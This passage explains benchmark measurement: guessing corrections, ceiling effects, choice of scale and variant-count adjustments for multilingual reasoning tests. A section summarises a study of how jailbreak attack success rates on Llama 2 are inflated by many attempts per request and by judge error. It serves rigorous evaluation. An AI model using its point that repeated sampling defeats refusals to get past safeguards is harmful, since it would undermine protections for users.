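Even a real difference depends on the scale. On M3Kang, Kimi-Thinking-2506 scored 50.5% in English and 24.8% in the low-resource languages. The problems have five options, so guessing would give 20%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the arts, adjusts for guessing. If *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options, the adjusted score is

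$$\frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

A perfect model scores 1 and a guessing model scores 0 on average. Kimi's scores become

$$\frac{0.505 - 0.2}{0.8} \approx 38\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.248 - 0.2}{0.8} = 6\%$$

Kimi seems to keep half of its ability in the low-resource languages before the correction for guessing, but it keeps only about a sixth afterward. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, makes the same correction by subtracting a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, which would be a quarter with five options.

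The correction assumes that a model either answers correctly without guessing or picks at random from all five options. If it can rule out two wrong options, its guesses will be right a third of the time, and the corrected score will be too high. An output without a readable answer isn't a guess, so the correction shouldn't penalize it. Torres-Camps and colleagues recorded such outputs separately, so someone with the raw results could leave them out of the correction.

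Ceiling effects are harder to correct. Suppose that switching to Swahili always halves a model's odds of a correct answer, and that the problems within each test are equally hard.

| Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Swahili | Language gap |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 98 | 1 |
| 80 | 67 | 13 |
| 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |

The disadvantage is the same in every row, but the gap ranges from 1 to 17 points. On the easiest test the model solves nearly every problem in both languages, and on the hardest it fails most problems in both. *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic puzzles, found reasoning gaps between languages only at intermediate complexity. A test can also stop showing a gap as models improve. According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), the reported accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 34% when the test came out in 2021 to 96.8%, and on MATH from 6.2%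 to 94.8%.

A tester can use a trial run to look for suitable problems. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how answers change when users move to a new model, ran 30 questions from each of eleven benchmarks ten times on each of three models. It kept a benchmark only if, on at least 35% of these questions, at least one model was right between 10% and 90% of the time. It then left the trial results out of the main analysis so that luck in the trial could not bias the findings.

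The choice of scale also affects whether language and modality seem to interact. In the earlier example, the model solved 61% of the photographed Swahili problems. If photographs lowered accuracy by the same number of points in both languages, the expected figure would be 73%, a gap of 12 points. If they reduced the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in both languages, it would be about 66%, a gap of only 5 points. Neither scale is always right, so an interaction that appears on both is more convincing.

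Worst-case scores also need adjusting when tests differ in their number of variants, because each extra variant is another chance to fail a seed. To compare a test that has ten variants per seed with one that has five, the tester can calculate the average result over every possible choice of five from the ten. For example, if a model solves nine of the ten variants, the share of choices that avoid the failed one is

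$$\binom{9}{5} \Big/ \binom{10}{5} = \frac{126}{252} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The seed therefore counts as half solved. The comparison is still fair only if the two tests use similar kinds of variant.

### When can two failure rates be compared?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They say that the quantities behind the rates must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence) and that the rates must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). A confidence interval covers only sampling error, so a narrow one doesn't show that a comparison meets either condition.

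Their main example of the first condition is a study in which a new attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one success, while the older one was judged on a single response. If a single attempt succeeds just 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 98\%$$

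Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests, without any attack, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. At a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 attacks had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

A search for reasoning failures can make a model look worse in one language only because it got more attempts in that language. Suppose a program rewrites each Swahili problem up to 50 times and stops when the model fails. If the model makes a random error 2% of the time and the rewrites have no effect, the program will still find a failure on about 64% of the problems. Comparing that with the 2% error rate on the original English problems would suggest a large language gap. For a fair comparison, the English problems should get the same 50 rewrites. The tester should also run the original problems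 50 times without rewriting them, to find out whether the rewrites have any effect.

Measurement can fail even when both systems have the same number of attempts. In another example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%. The measured rates are

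$$0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 46\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 60\%$$

The second system looks 14 points less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. MGSM's original marking program had a similar effect when it marked down GPT-5's French answers but not DeepSeek R1's. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system. For reasoning tests, that means checking the marking for each model, language and modality.

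Researchers have found that some requests in a well-known safety test weren't harmful. Only one of the ten requests in its political activities category would clearly break the rules it was meant to test. Similarly, if the answer key for a math problem is wrong, a model marked as failing may have answered correctly. Comparisons between categories are also weak because nobody has made sure that the requests are equally difficult. A model that fails 30% of geometry problems and 10% of algebra problems may just have been given harder geometry problems.

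Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these conditions to red-teaming that only aims to show a failure exists. A tester who finds a Kazakh photograph that a model misreads in every fresh run has found a real fault, whatever the failure rate elsewhere. The conditions matter once the tester claims that the model does worse in Kazakh than in English, or that one model does worse than another.

Which rate to compare also depends on who is using the model. An attacker can try hundreds of times and needs to succeed only once, so the chance of at least one success is a reasonable measure of that threat. A pupil usually asks a maths question once, so the failure rate on a single attempt is more relevant.
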